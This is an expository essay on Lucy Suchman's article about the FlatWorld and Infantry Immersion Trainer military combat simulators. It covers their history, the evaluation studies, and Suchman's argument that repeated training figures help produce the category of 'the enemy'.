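# Lucy Suchman's "Configuring the Other" on immersive military training simulation

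## The article and the simulations it examines

Lucy Suchman's article *Configuring the Other* examines the rooms and software in which the United States military rehearses close combat. It appeared on 20 July 2016 in the peer-reviewed journal *Catalyst: Feminism, Theory, Technoscience*. It focuses on FlatWorld, a room-sized simulator that a team at the University of Southern California (USC) developed between 2001 and 2007, and the Marine Corps training site that adopted FlatWorld's ideas. In both, trainees walk through a physical set and meet life-size computer-generated people, some of whom they are supposed to shoot. Engineers call this combination of real rooms, live actors and projected figures "mixed reality".

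Suchman is an anthropologist and Professor Emerita at Lancaster University. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lucy Suchman*, she earlier spent twenty years as a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and helped found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. She studied how people work with machines before she began studying war. In a 2013 talk, *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary* (2016), she traced her interest in war to a newspaper caption about armed robots "helping to keep humans away from danger", which left out the humans the robots would aim at.

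Suchman argues that simulation helps to produce the category of "the enemy" that it seems only to depict, by rehearsing the same figures over and over, and that it fixes the trainee's view to that of his own side. Militaries, by contrast, usually describe simulator training as practice in recognition, in which a Marine learns to tell an enemy who is already out there from a bystander. Suchman also doubts that the simulators deliver the realism their builders promise, but she takes the promises seriously because they have consequences. The article is about training people and mentions armed drones and robots only in passing.

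### From an Army institute to a Marine Corps town

In 1996 the National Research Council held a workshop in Irvine, California, attended by about sixty people, half from the entertainment industry and the rest from universities and the Department of Defense. To continue the conversation, the Army awarded USC a five-year, $45 million contract in August 1999 to set up the Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT). In Hill's *'Go Build the Holodeck'*, the institute's director recalls that its sponsors asked for the room from *Star Trek* that can simulate any place and anyone. Nextgov's *Army turns to Hollywood for realism* (2000) reports that ICT officially opened in the autumn of 2000, with *Star Trek* and *M\*A\*S\*H* actors among the guests.

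FlatWorld was the institute's first attempt at the holodeck. A "flat" is the movable wall panel of a film set. The FlatWorld team replaced some flats with large rear-projection screens that could look like a plaster wall or the front of a building. The November 2001 prototype was a single room with two of these "digital flats" and two real walls, as Pair, Treskunov and Piepol explain in *Leveraging Hollywood Set Design Techniques to Enhance Ad Hoc Immersive Display Systems*. Paramount Studios built the walls and props. Users could open a real door and see a computer-generated street on the screen behind it, and polarised glasses gave the street depth. Fans blew wind and the floor shook. In his own account, *FlatWorld*, lead designer Jarrell Pair explains that the team used physical sets because ordinary virtual reality headsets restricted how people moved and nobody could touch anything in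 the virtual world.

Money then ran short, and Pair told Suchman that the project foundered until 2003, when the team reworked it into a demonstration for Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma. There, soldiers in a FlatWorld room rehearsed calling artillery and bombs onto targets they were observing. A working version followed in 2004. CBS News' *Urban Warfare On A Sound Stage* describes two lieutenants crouching in a wrecked apartment heated to 90 degrees Fahrenheit. Looking through a "window" that was really a screen, they found an insurgent position across a river and radioed its coordinates. An operator behind a sliding door controlled the weather and could simulate a sniper's bullet passing anyone who kept his head up too long. The Marines wanted the enemy in the same room as the trainees, rather than at a distance and viewed through binoculars as at Fort Sill.

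In the spring of 2006, Lieutenant General James Mattis called for a trainer that would put Marines in a simulated Iraqi village without their having to leave the United States. That November, a contractor for the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the Navy and Marine Corps, stopped at the ICT's booth at an Army conference and mentioned that the Marines were interested in FlatWorld. In April 2007 the Office of Naval Research (2007) announced $1.3 million for two systems, one at Camp Pendleton in California and one near Quantico, Virginia. The Army had paid for the institute and its early work, and the Marines took up the idea about seven years after the first contract.

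The Camp Pendleton project was originally going to occupy a few rooms in an existing simulation centre. A Marine colonel asked for an empty tomato-packing plant instead, and a Marine Corps programme office found extra funds. The resulting Infantry Immersion Trainer (IIT) covered 32,000 square feet and cost $2.5 million, according to Rogers's *Marines unveil holographic technology for combat training* (2008).

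The IIT was a joint product that used FlatWorld's methods. The ICT announced in 2007, in *Marine Corps Using ICT Flatworld Technologies*, that the Marines were using its work, but the Office of Naval Research's *Infantry Immersion Trainer Begins Training Marines in a Virtual Environment* (2007) lists many builders. The ICT helped to project the characters and added sound and smell. The characters ran on software from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lockheed Martin wrote the instructors' controls, and Strategic Operations, a San Diego company with ties to a film and television studio, built the town. Suchman, however, treats the trainer as the culmination of FlatWorld, and the abstract of her article presents both of the films it discusses as demonstrations of FlatWorld.

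More than 12,400 people had passed through the trainer by November 2009, and in March 2010 the Marine Corps turned its Iraqi village into a copy of Now Zad in Afghanistan, as Boothe reported in *Afghan conflict prompts change to combat simulator* (2010). Marines were still training at the Camp Pendleton IIT in February 2020. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT) also remains an Army-sponsored centre, and in 2024 it announced a new five-year contract worth $181.3 million.

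### Inside the tomato factory

A squad that trained there in the winter of 2007–08 wore its usual gear and paintball masks, and carried rifles that fired marking rounds instead of bullets. The streets were about three people wide and ended after twenty or thirty feet at the wall of another house. Washing hung on lines, and propane tanks stood about. At one end was a market where live role-players milled between the stalls or called out to passers-by. The builders' own account, *Challenges of Scenario Design in a Mixed-Reality Environment* (Dean, Milham and colleagues, 2008), describes the role-players as people "of Middle Eastern descent". *Immersion trainer readies BLT 2/5 for combat*, a report by the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit on one day's training, 30 January 2008, identifies them as Iraqis. A young rifleman froze that day when a pyrotechnic rocket flew down an alley over his head.

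Each house had one room, with working doors, tea sets, hookahs and wall hangings, and machinery pumped a musky smell through the building. When the squad opened a door, it might find a projection or an actor playing a resident. According to Lawlor's *Warfighters Delve Into Training*, only ten of the 42 rooms had equipment for virtual scenes.

In one of those ten, a projector in the rafters threw life-size figures, which the builders called avatars, onto a patch of wall about five feet square. An avatar could turn, duck or raise a weapon, but it could not walk around the house because it could appear only on that patch. Schaffer, Cullen and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed and Augmented Reality for Marine Corps Training*, call the early scenes "shoot-or-no-shoot" scenarios. The Marines came through the door, saw the figures and decided whether to fire, all within seconds.

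An operator controlled the avatars out of sight, from a room full of monitors. The operator followed the squad on camera and often relied on instructors to report by voice what the trainees were doing before choosing an avatar's next move. That took time, so the builders automated one reaction, the response to being shot. A camera detected hits on the wall, and the avatar could respond immediately. Accounts differ on what the camera detected. An operator in one of the films that Suchman discusses says that thermal cameras registered the impact of the dummy rounds, while Schaffer and colleagues describe an infrared camera that picked up the spot made by a laser on the rifle. The system also distinguished between wounds. A shot to the heart, spine or head brought the avatar down, while a hit elsewhere might have to be followed by several more. Instructors judged afterwards whether the Marine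 should have fired at all.

The illusion was weakest where the projection met the furniture. Dean and colleagues describe a terrorist projected behind a couch. Marines learn to move around a suspect to see more of him while keeping him in view. A trainee who tried this with the projected man found only the back edge of a real couch against a real wall, because the man was a flat image.

### The archive and the two films

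Suchman says that her account rests on records, not on time spent with the project. In April 2012 she met Pair in a coffee shop near the ICT and asked where the project's archive was. He supposed that he had most of it. Four months later he sent her more than 1,000 files, three gigabytes in all, which ran from FlatWorld's precursors to its last installations and included nothing classified or proprietary. Suchman calls this archive her field site. It is good evidence of what the designers and the Marines chose to display, but not of what the trainees took away from the training.

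The first of her two films is a guided tour of FlatWorld from 2005, and the article's appendix transcribes part of it. The lead designer, whom Suchman calls J, walks through the set with a tablet and triggers events. A drone crosses the open doorway and reappears in the window, to show that one continuous world surrounds the room. When someone knocks, J opens the door to a masked gunman who shouts in Arabic and fires, and J removes him with a tap. An American soldier appears and orders everyone out. In the alley behind the house, a boy on a balcony waves, taunts the visitors and throws stones that can be heard bouncing on the floor. In *Micro-Ethnographies of the Screen*, Leopard, an outside scholar who took a similar tour, also remembered an alley. The figure who appeared there was sometimes an enemy fighter and at other times a fellow soldier or a civilian.

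*Full Immersion*, the second film, is a short documentary about the IIT by the American public broadcaster PBS. Its correspondent, Douglas Rushkoff, follows Marines through the rooms, sits with the operator and talks to the centre's director, Tom Buscemi. The edited footage shows the same assault on a room more than once, from different angles.

Suchman dates the media demonstration behind PBS's film *High-Tech Training* to September 2007, which is almost certainly too early. The text accompanying the film gives that month for the facility's opening and does not say when the filming took place. Even the opening date is doubtful, because the Office of Naval Research, Rogers and Boothe put the opening in November, Dean and colleagues say that Marines began to use the site "around November", and Suchman herself gives November for the first training. According to a caption in the film, hundreds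 of Marines have already trained there, and the operator agrees that training takes place almost every day. But relatively few Marines had been through when Rogers attended the press unveiling in January 2008. PBS posted the film on 29 April 2009, so it was most likely filmed in 2008 or early 2009. Suchman's reading of the scenes does not depend on the month, but the Marines on screen were using a working facility, not previewing an unfinished one.

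### Five terms, and what they mean in the room

Three military terms recur in the article. In a 2015 article on drones and armed robots, Suchman had already connected them with the legal justification of killing. Situational awareness means perceiving and understanding one's surroundings, including who or what is a threat. In *Full Immersion*, an instructor asks a squad what has just blown it up. One trainee guesses a rocket-propelled grenade, but it was an artillery shell that had been lying on the ground, and the first team had walked past it.

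Before using force, a soldier must make a positive identification, which is a judgement that a person or object is a legitimate military target. In the film, a Marine shoots a projected woman. The operator counts the run as a failure because the trainees hit an innocent civilian, and says the debriefing will stress "proper target identification".

An imminent threat is an attack close enough to justify force in self-defence before it happens. Two gunmen on the wall who swing their rifles towards the door pose an imminent threat, unlike the woman in a headscarf next to them, who only moves her eyes.

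Rules of engagement are the orders that state when and how soldiers may use force, so they determine how a Marine may act on the first three judgements. Schaffer and colleagues describe instructors' controls that let an operator make an avatar fire at the Marines, surrender, or wave its weapon and rant. Few trainees would need to think long about the first two, but a Marine has to know the rules to respond to a man who shouts and waves a rifle without aiming it.

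Suchman takes the last term, figuration, from the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, who proposed that technologies are figurations in material form. It means the way a person or place is given a recognisable form and the associations that go with it. In the film, for example, someone picks an entry from a drop-down menu and a suicide bomber strapped with explosives appears. A designer had to decide beforehand what a suicide bomber looks like. By 2013, most scenarios in the software also gave each avatar a "hostile" or "non-hostile" role that limited what it could do. The scenario's author had therefore already decided who the enemy was, though a Marine who came through the door still had to work it out.

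## The Marine Corps' case for immersive training, and how it was tested

The Marine Corps wanted its riflemen to practise that judgement in California before they had to make it in Iraq. Greg Knapp, executive director of the Joint Warfighting Center at US Joint Forces Command, said in 2008 that "the first firefight should be no worse than the last simulation." Schwetje (2009), a Marine major, quotes him in *Integrating Intelligence and Building Teams Within the Infantry Immersion Trainer* and gives the casualty figures behind this aim. Of the 998 Marines who had died in Iraq by September 2007, 646 were infantrymen. He also cites earlier studies which found that anyone who survives a first firefight is more likely to survive the rest of the tour, and suggests that a run through the IIT could be that first firefight. The inference is weak because the survivors may already have been more skilled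 or better placed than those who died, so the fight need not have taught them anything.

The fullest official version of the case is the Naval Research Advisory Committee's *Immersive Simulation for Marine Corps Small Unit Training*, by a panel from industry, medicine, universities and the military. The panel argued that simulators had already proved effective for training pilots and sailors, and could do the same for the infantry, which had suffered a disproportionate share of American casualties since the Second World War. It also argued that junior leaders were making decisions with consequences far beyond their immediate surroundings. The panel predicted that Marines would in future face their first combat in a simulator, and that this would save lives.

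### Stress, speed and the harmless mistake

The IIT's builders called it a "stress inoculation tool". In *Perception during use of force*, Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021) compare the idea to a vaccine, which prepares the immune system by exposing it to a weakened virus. A simulated fight exposes the trainee to noise, confusion and some pain at a level he can handle, so that a real one overwhelms him less. Acute stress shifts a person's attention from what he set out to do to whatever appears in front of him. A Marine with his weapon raised may then shoot at any figure because it could be a threat. Exposure may not be enough to prevent this, however. Biggs and colleagues cite research on police officers in which anxiety made them more inclined to shoot, and practice alone did not correct their decisions.

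The builders also wanted Marines to be faster. The observe-orient-decide-act loop, which comes from the American fighter pilot John Boyd, describes a fight as a cycle that each side repeats, with the advantage going to whoever completes it faster. In an IIT room, a Marine observes three figures on the wall. He orients himself by relating them to what he knows, including the rules of engagement and what he met in the last house. He decides whether to fire, then acts, which changes the scene and starts the loop again. Dean and colleagues described the trainer as a "decision house" that would quicken this loop while also helping Marines to make "correct legal, ethical, and moral decisions". These aims can conflict, because a Marine in a hurry may rush the orienting step, when he tells a gunman from a householder. Suchman distrusts the ideal of a Marine trained to be both quick and right.

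The trainer also lets Marines make mistakes, such as shooting the wrong avatar, without hurting anyone. By contrast, Schwetje points out that someone died at Camp Pendleton in October 2006 in a drill that was supposed to involve no live fire. Instructors can also go over the mistakes afterwards. Miles, in *Immersive training builds small-unit decision-making skills*, describes a demonstration that Joint Forces Command ran at the IIT in a mock Afghan village. Marines wore sensors on their helmets, weapons and knees, and cameras and microphones covered the site, so evaluators could later retrace every step with the squad. Everyday training made less use of the equipment, and according to Schwetje, some units held their debriefing in a dirt car park without any technology.

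### The killings in Iraq

At the press unveiling in January 2008, Colonel Clarke Lethin, chief of staff of the 1st Marine Expeditionary Force, said that Marines in Iraq now faced "more no-shoots than shoots" and that the Corps wanted to be sure of "shooting the right people". Rogers reported Lethin's remarks alongside three criminal cases involving Marines from the same base. In Haditha, on 19 November 2005, Marines had killed 24 civilians. In Hamdaniya, in April 2006, others had kidnapped and executed a grandfather. Investigators were looking into the alleged murder of detainees in Fallujah in 2004. Rogers also cited a Pentagon survey in which only 40 per cent of Marines said they would report a member of their unit for killing or wounding an innocent civilian.

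Practice in split-second judgement would have helped little in two of these cases, because the Hamdaniya victim and the Fallujah detainees were already captives when Marines killed them. Haditha is closer to what Marines rehearse in the IIT, since the killings there happened while Marines were clearing houses. But the dispute at the squad leader's trial was about what the rules allowed. William Kallop, his former platoon commander, testified that any force against a house was justified once it counted as "hostile". He said that nothing in the training before Haditha suggested Marines had to tell combatants from noncombatants inside. According to the Los Angeles Times (2012), a Marine lawyer replied that Kallop had misread the rules of engagement.

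Kallop could have been right about the training and the lawyer about the rules. If so, a room where instructors fail a squad for hitting a bystander would have taught those Marines something new, provided the instructors did not share Kallop's reading. No Marine went to prison over Haditha, and Victor Hansen, a former Army lawyer, complained in The World's *Haditha war crime rulings leaves soldiers with second thoughts* (2013) that the trial had not clarified the rules either.

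### Two days in December 2007

The first evaluation of the IIT took place on 5 and 6 December 2007, about a month after training began. Dean and colleagues reported the evaluation. Their group included an engineer from Lockheed Martin, which had helped build the trainer, and the director of the centre that ran it.

On the first day, two units went through the town and then filled in questionnaires rating its usefulness for training from 1 ("not useful") to 5 ("extremely useful"). One was an infantry unit just back from Iraq. The other was a transition team, a group that advises foreign forces, whose members had not yet deployed together. Both considered the site useful for five of eight training objectives. They gave their highest ratings to rules of engagement and escalation of force (the graduated steps from warning someone to shooting). They gave their lowest rating to defeating roadside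 bombs, because the full bomb simulator was not yet running, and their second lowest to working with artillery and aircraft, because the staff had not learned to operate the equipment.

Both units also preferred the IIT to traditional training. The infantrymen rated it "extremely useful" both compared with that training and as preparation for the area they had just left. The transition team, who had to imagine a posting, rated it useful as preparation. Both units thought it very good for communication within a squad and less good for communication with higher levels of command.

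On the second day the evaluators walked one expert through the site. They had chosen 31 of the 95 objectives in the Marines' pre-deployment programme and listed the cues a trainee would have to notice or respond to for each one. The expert judged whether each cue was good enough for training.

| Training area | Cues required | Cues usable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting to a sniper, ambush or bomb | 12 | 12 | 100% |
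| "Guardian Angel" (a hidden Marine watching over the others) | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| "Iraqi Culture (101)" | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Room clearing | 42 | 37 | 88% |
| Rules of engagement and escalation of force | 21 | 16 | 76% |
| Observation on patrol | 29 | 17 | 59% |
| Observation from a fixed post | 31 | 15 | 48% |
| Close air support | 46 | 22 | 48% |

The expert did not mind that the door handles were round, although those in Iraq were lever-shaped. He objected to the clean streets, because Marines cannot learn to spot a suspicious heap of rubbish in a town with hardly any. The trainer was therefore better at teaching Marines to react than to notice, although noticing is the core of situational awareness. Dean and colleagues treated a score above 50 per cent as good and admitted that the threshold was subjective. The 11 usable cues for "Iraqi Culture (101)" mean that one man with experience of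 Iraq thought the town contained what the lesson required. The evaluators did not ask him whether the lesson gave a fair picture of Iraqis.

The evaluation also could not show that the IIT made Marines less likely to kill bystanders, because nobody counted wrongful shootings, even of avatars, before and after the training. The high rating for rules of engagement reflects what the Marines felt they had practised. They gave it even though the expert found that the site lacked adequate versions of five of the 21 cues the subject required.

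### Confidence, scores and stress

Knerr (2007), an Army psychologist, had already described the weakness of this kind of evidence in *Immersive Simulation Training for the Dismounted Soldier*. He reviewed evaluations of virtual simulators for soldiers on foot and found that they involved small groups and little training. Soldiers consistently reported that they had improved, and observers generally agreed, if informally. Knerr wanted a large study to measure whether skills learned in a simulator carried over to live exercises. He also warned that trainees might treat a simulator as a video game and practise things that would be foolish in a real fight. The Naval Research Advisory Committee was optimistic but conceded that the Marines lacked measures of effectiveness. Its best example came from Canada, where experienced assessors passed student tank commanders earlier and in greater numbers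 when they had spent part of their classroom time in a simulator.

Measuring anything at the IIT was difficult because it was a working range. A study of skill retention that Schwetje mentions fell from 40 participants on its first day to 16 on its second because the unit had other duties. His own experiment, with 153 Marines, tested whether a planning room improved training there. The 93 who used the room felt more confident than the 60 who did not, but most of the 93 were infantrymen and most of the 60 were not. Evaluators saw no significant difference in how well the two groups communicated on patrol. More revealingly, Schwetje observed that Marines paid more attention to the live role-players than to the avatars projected on the wall. They hesitated over the avatars and made mistakes because they were unsure whether to engage them, and hesitating because a target looks like a projection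 does not teach restraint. Schwetje recommended testing units before and after their training.

Kobus, Viklund and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing Operational Decision Making*, did test 66 infantrymen before and after training at the IIT. Each man read or listened to 12 dilemmas on a laptop and rated the effectiveness of five possible responses to each. He then went through three training scenarios with his squad and answered 12 similar dilemmas. The researchers used the average ratings of 11 IIT trainers, all former Marines with combat experience, as the standard for a good answer, and dropped any dilemma on which the trainers did not agree closely. A trainee's score was the average squared difference between his ratings and the trainers', so a lower score was better.

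After training, the unit's answers were significantly closer to the trainers'. On squad skills, which the unit had come to practise, more than 80 per cent of the men improved. On communication, which only two of the 12 dilemmas tested, the answers moved significantly further from the trainers'. Kobus and colleagues could not explain this. They note a similar result in the Joint Forces Command demonstration, whose manager had told Miles that participants performed better on every run.

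The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from taking a similar test twice. The trainers taught the men and were also the standard they were measured against, so the men may have learned what IIT staff think without getting better at judging a stranger in a doorway. Kobus and colleagues list transfer to the field as one of the questions still to be answered.

A simulator can also raise stress without improving anyone's decisions. In *Inducing Stress in Warfighters during Simulation-Based Training*, Carroll, Winslow and colleagues (2014) studied experienced Marine sergeants using desktop computers at Camp Geiger in North Carolina. Their analysis covered 13 men who led squads, five in a version designed to be stressful and eight in the course's usual version. They recorded physiological data from the five. Each of these five planned a mission, briefed it to an instructor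 who kept a blank face, took questions from his peers, fought the mission on screen and was then debriefed.

Their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rose significantly above its resting level at every stage. It rose least during the simulated combat, less than when the men stood up to be judged. Their reported anxiety rose while the other group's fell, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated the training at only 4.4 out of 10 for stressfulness. The result supports the first half of the inoculation argument, that training can produce measurable stress. Carroll and colleagues did not test whether that stress protected anyone later.

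### Counting shots at unarmed people

Biggs and colleagues did count the error that worried Lethin. Their 24 participants, all men from the Army and the Marine Corps, cleared a building with three role-players inside: an armed attacker, an unarmed man who came towards them shouting, and an unarmed man who surrendered or did as he was told. Seven of the 24 fired on at least one of the unarmed men before a course in close combat, and none did afterwards.

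The course included a harsh form of inoculation. Two men faced each other in a room 4.9 metres square, without cover, and fired non-lethal rounds from pistols. On average, each man was hit 69 times in about half an hour, and his level of the stress hormone cortisol rose more than sixfold. Afterwards the men underestimated how long the exercise had lasted and how often they had hit each other. Men who had fired on an unarmed man before the course tended to underestimate the most. The researchers suggest that instructors could use these errors to identify people not ready for the field.

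Of all these studies, this one comes closest to supporting the Marine Corps' case, but Biggs and colleagues say they cannot show that the course caused the improvement. They had no control group, and by the second test every participant knew that the building might contain unarmed people. They also report the second result for all 24 men, although one had missed that test through illness. The setting matters too, because the men trained in a modular shooting house against live opponents whose rounds hurt, and the IIT's avatars could not cause pain. The researchers also did not compare role-players of different appearance, although psychologists have done so in other shooting experiments.

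### The trainer in 2025 and 2026

Infantry and other Marine units still use the IIT. In April 2025 Townsend (2025), a Marine photographer, recorded riflemen engaging role-players there in a demonstration for visitors from a think tank. *9th Comm utilizes infantry immersion trainer* (Lizarde, 2026) shows a communication battalion at the site on 2 April 2026, and *13th MEU* (Diaz Montes De Oca, 2026) shows an infantry battalion landing team there six days later. An intelligence battalion followed in May. According to the captions, the trainer is meant to improve decision-making, unit cohesion and "combat efficiency". This stated purpose no longer includes Lethin's concern with not shooting, though the captions are too short to prove that the training has dropped it.

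In June 2026, Terrill reported in *Inside the Marine Corps' Call of Duty training experiment* that Marine Corps University had also begun using the commercial video game to improve decisions under pressure.

It is less clear whom the trainer's scenarios now depict. The original town was openly Iraqi. Ortiz (2026), in *1st Intelligence Battalion executes infantry immersion training*, shows a Marine carrying a "simulated combatant" but does not give the combatant's nationality, and Townsend does not identify the people his role-players portrayed. Training and Education Command's *Campaign Plan 2025* sets the pace of Marine training by a "peer-level adversary" and draws on the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. That adversary is the enemy the Corps as a whole is preparing for, and the scenarios at Camp Pendleton may or may not depict it.

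## Suchman's case that the simulations script and produce an enemy

Evaluators at the IIT measured how well Marines judged the figures in front of them. Suchman asks who decided what those figures would look like, and what happens when squad after squad meets the same ones. She starts with the details of the two films.

### The tour of 2005

The tour starts outside a closed door. J, the lead designer, checks that the camera is running, and someone calls "Action." A visitor can already hear distant gunfire and Islamic calls to prayer before seeing any inhabitants. The simulation pairs the call to prayer with gunfire, though in an Iraqi town it sounds five times a day whether or not anyone is shooting.

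J explains that this is not "a story-based demo". He wants to show what the equipment can do, and leaves his viewers to imagine how the military might use it. Suchman thinks the equipment is still full of stories. The drone that crosses the doorway carries a camera, which J recommends for picking out targets. To show that he can raise the stress level, he lands a very loud helicopter in the street and shuts the door on it. Then a masked gunman knocks. "Whoops, it's a bad guy," J says. He stands still under fire, then says "Shoot him" to make the man vanish. He then praises the way the gun seemed to stick out of the screen.

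After a second knock, an American soldier edges into view. J calls him "our hero" and says the idea is to imply that the soldier shot the gunman. J has just removed the gunman himself, so he is supplying a plot for a demonstration that he said had none. The soldier shouts in English that the area is hostile. A car drives up with another gunman firing from it, and J retreats through the back door to the alley, where American vehicles are waiting. The boy on the balcony calls "Hey US, over here!" and then throws his stones.

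The film unsettled Suchman, mainly because J was so calm. In the 2013 talk, Suchman wondered how he could be "so immune to its figurations". He talks about people and equipment in the same way: stress goes up and down, figures are nicely life-sized, and bad guys appear and disappear with the touch of a pen. His tone is weak evidence of his attitude, since any engineer who shows the simulation to enough visitors will get used to the gunman. The gunman himself is better evidence, because someone had to build him, and J could count on his audience to know at once what a masked man shouting in Arabic was there for.

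### The assault that PBS filmed

The PBS crew spent a day at the IIT in early February 2009, as McNally explains in *Digital Nation suits up* (2009). The trainer's director had told McNally that the crew would have to join the exercise in costume so that they would not distract the Marines. Her notes of that conversation include the instruction to get "dressed up as an Iraqi woman", so a costume was enough for an American television worker to count as an Iraqi in the simulated town.

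*Full Immersion* opens with a squad running down an alley, each man with a hand on the shoulder of the man in front, while the call to prayer plays, which Suchman describes as the standard audio signature of the Islamic Other for Western audiences. Someone orders the door broken down, and the Marines pour into a room with a bed and a wall tapestry, fire at something off camera and call "Clear!" The camera then turns to a wall full of bullet marks and the projected woman in a headscarf, whose eyes slide mechanically from side to side. Suchman asks who she is, whom the Marines have just shot, and where the death is that should follow gunfire in somebody's bedroom.

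Later in the film the woman reappears with two gunmen beside her, who aim at the viewer and then drop below the edge of the picture. In another version, a man in a chequered scarf stands in front of a woman and child. He falls and they duck. Suchman warns against treating these cuts as one continuous event. A viewer first sees armed men break into a home with a woman in it, and only afterwards sees the enemy who justifies the break-in. But PBS chose that order, and the Marines who came through the door presumably saw everyone at once.

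Suchman sees the suicide bomber that an operator selects from a menu as a stereotype. He wears his explosive belt in plain view, although a real bomber tries to blend in. The designers made the belt visible because a Marine has only seconds to read a flat picture and would otherwise have nothing to judge by. But a trainee who learns to look for the belt is learning the designers' idea of a bomber.

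In the film, Private First Class Taylor Vena also describes a mistake he made in training. "I actually shot a civilian," he says, explaining that the person was standing a little too close to the insurgent and that he himself was shooting with his left hand. He laughs a little and says he is glad it happened on the screen. For the Marine Corps, the IIT exists to allow harmless mistakes like this one. Vena doesn't mention mistaking the civilian for an insurgent, and he treats the labels "civilian" and "insurgent" as plain facts about the figures on the wall.

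The unit will go to Afghanistan later in the year, according to a caption that follows. Suchman points out that nobody in the film remarks on the Iraqi scenery. The mismatch is less damning than it looks, because McNally wrote in May 2009 that she did not yet know whether the unit was bound for Iraq or Afghanistan. In February the staff may well have had no way to match the set to the war. They could also have argued that Marines clear a room in much the same way in either country. But Arabic is not one of Afghanistan's main languages, and lessons in Iraqi manners would have been of doubtful use there. The Corps evidently thought the difference mattered, since it rebuilt the village as an Afghan one a year later.

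### Real and virtual, American and Other, friend and enemy

Suchman finds three divisions between "us" and "them" in these scenes: real people and virtual ones, Americans and Others (Arab in general, and Iraqi or Afghan in particular), and friends and enemies. She argues that the divisions work together, and that the difference between Americans and Others leads to the difference between friends and enemies.

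Dress does much to mark the gunman at J's door as the enemy. He wears a mask, while the American wears full, recognisable kit. Language does more, because the gunman's Arabic goes untranslated while the soldier gives his warning in English. The call to prayer marks the whole place as foreign and dangerous before anyone appears.

In FlatWorld the fighters on both sides are men, while women and children are people to protect or worry about. Tom Buscemi, the IIT's director, says in a film that "we pop up women and children, the innocents", among the insurgents. Suchman cites the scholar Christiane Wilke, who argues that treating women and children as the model civilians encourages soldiers to see every man of fighting age as a combatant. The IIT did not go quite that far, since in the same film a man in traditional dress, played by a live actor, shakes a Marine's hand.

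The three divisions also fail to line up more often than her summary suggests. J's hero is as virtual as the gunman. The man who shakes hands is real and a friend, though plainly cast as an Other. The boy on the balcony speaks English but throws stones. Most importantly, the operator fails the Marines for shooting the woman in the headscarf. If being an Other were enough to make someone an enemy, the IIT would have nothing to teach. Still, although many of the Others in the two films are harmless, every enemy is an Other and no American is ever a threat, so a Marine practises picking out dangerous people only among foreigners.

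The Mission Rehearsal Exercise, an earlier project at the ICT, had no enemy at its centre. *Toward the Holodeck*, by Swartout, Hill and colleagues, describes the scenario. A trainee plays a young Army lieutenant who drives into a Balkan village to meet his platoon. One of the platoon's vehicles has been in a collision, and a boy lies badly hurt in the street. His mother rocks beside him, murmuring in Serbo-Croatian. Across town, an angry crowd has surrounded a weapons inspection team that needs the platoon's help. The lieutenant has to decide whether to split his force while a television cameraman films him.

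The mother was the only character with a software model of emotion, which calculated her feelings from how her plans were going. The designers also had an actor record her voice because they thought synthetic speech would be too flat for her. They used synthetic speech for the American sergeant, who had to answer a wider range of questions. He tells the lieutenant that the others "shot out from the side street", so the trainee hears the facts from an American man and the anguish from a foreign woman.

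Suchman reads the mother as a familiar feminine object in which the designers concentrated the scene's emotion. She adds that the graphics of the time could not show two characters touching, so the mother could not hold her son. The designers saw this as a flaw that better software would fix, and Suchman notes that such flaws readily become reasons for more funding. But the lieutenant must decide whether to call a helicopter for an injured foreign child, and nobody in the street is a target. The exercise supports her point about which characters get to explain and which get to weep, but it is evidence against the idea that a foreign figure in a military simulation is always being made into an enemy.

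The exercise also had a literal script. Swartout and colleagues planned a story in which fixed sequences of events linked "nodes" where the trainee could act freely. The designers set conditions that determined which sequence came next, and they did not want the trainee to notice them. Officers who saw the prototype were impressed, and some remarked, "I've been there. This is almost too real."

### Der Derian's fear and Suchman's reply

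James Der Derian, a political theorist who has spent years watching American war games, had already worried about that reaction. In *Virtuous war/virtual theory*, Der Derian (2000) used "virtuous war" to mean conflict that a rich country fights from a distance, with few losses of its own and a moral justification. He feared that simulation and live video had closed the gap between real war and its virtual versions. In a high-tech rehearsal, he wrote, "one learns how to kill but not to take responsibility for it". In a later book he placed the ICT at the front of this movement.

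Suchman objects that he overstates the technology's effect and that there was never a clear border between the real and the virtual for it to erase. She thinks the two have been entangled from the start, because rehearsals have always drawn on remembered wars and prepared people for future ones. But she still wants to preserve the differences between them, above all "when it comes to wounding and killing".

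Suchman and Der Derian are closer than her contrast implies. Der Derian also wrote that war had always been a kind of virtual reality, because people in shock cannot take in what is happening to them, and that virtuous war is "still about killing". They disagree mainly about how much difference the new machines make. Vena's case supports Suchman on one point, since he has no trouble telling a screen from a street. On responsibility, it gives more support to Der Derian, because Vena shot a civilian and could laugh about it on screen.

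### From Butler's "sex" to "the enemy"

Suchman takes the model for her main argument from the philosopher Judith Butler. People commonly suppose that bodies come in two sexes and that social rules about men and women follow later. Butler replies that sorting bodies by sex is itself one of the rules. In a passage that *The need in thinking* quotes, she calls sex "an ideal construct which is forcibly materialized through time". Parents, schools and official forms keep treating a child as a girl, and correct her when she does not fit, until the category seems to be a simple fact about her body. Butler calls a category that works in this way performative. (Suchman quotes the line with "reiteration" in place of "time", which makes Butler's mechanism more explicit.)

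The geographer Derek Gregory had applied a similar idea to whole regions. Gregory (2012), in *Dis/Ordering the Orient*, argues that Edward Said called Orientalism a discourse because of its power to produce the "Orient" that it names. He adds that this power depends on circumstances. The same caution is useful for Suchman's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Some categories seem only to describe people, but repeated rules and routines make them real.
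2. "The enemy" is such a category. Armed forces need it, and a soldier is a soldier partly by virtue of having an enemy.
3. Training repeats the category. Marines meet the same kinds of figure in room after room, and instructors correct them when they shoot the wrong kind.
4. Marines see these figures only from their own side.
5. Training therefore does more than teach Marines to recognise enemies who already exist. It helps to produce the enemies they will recognise.

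Butler holds that a category that needs so much repetition is never quite finished. This gives Suchman hope that people could make "the enemy" differently.

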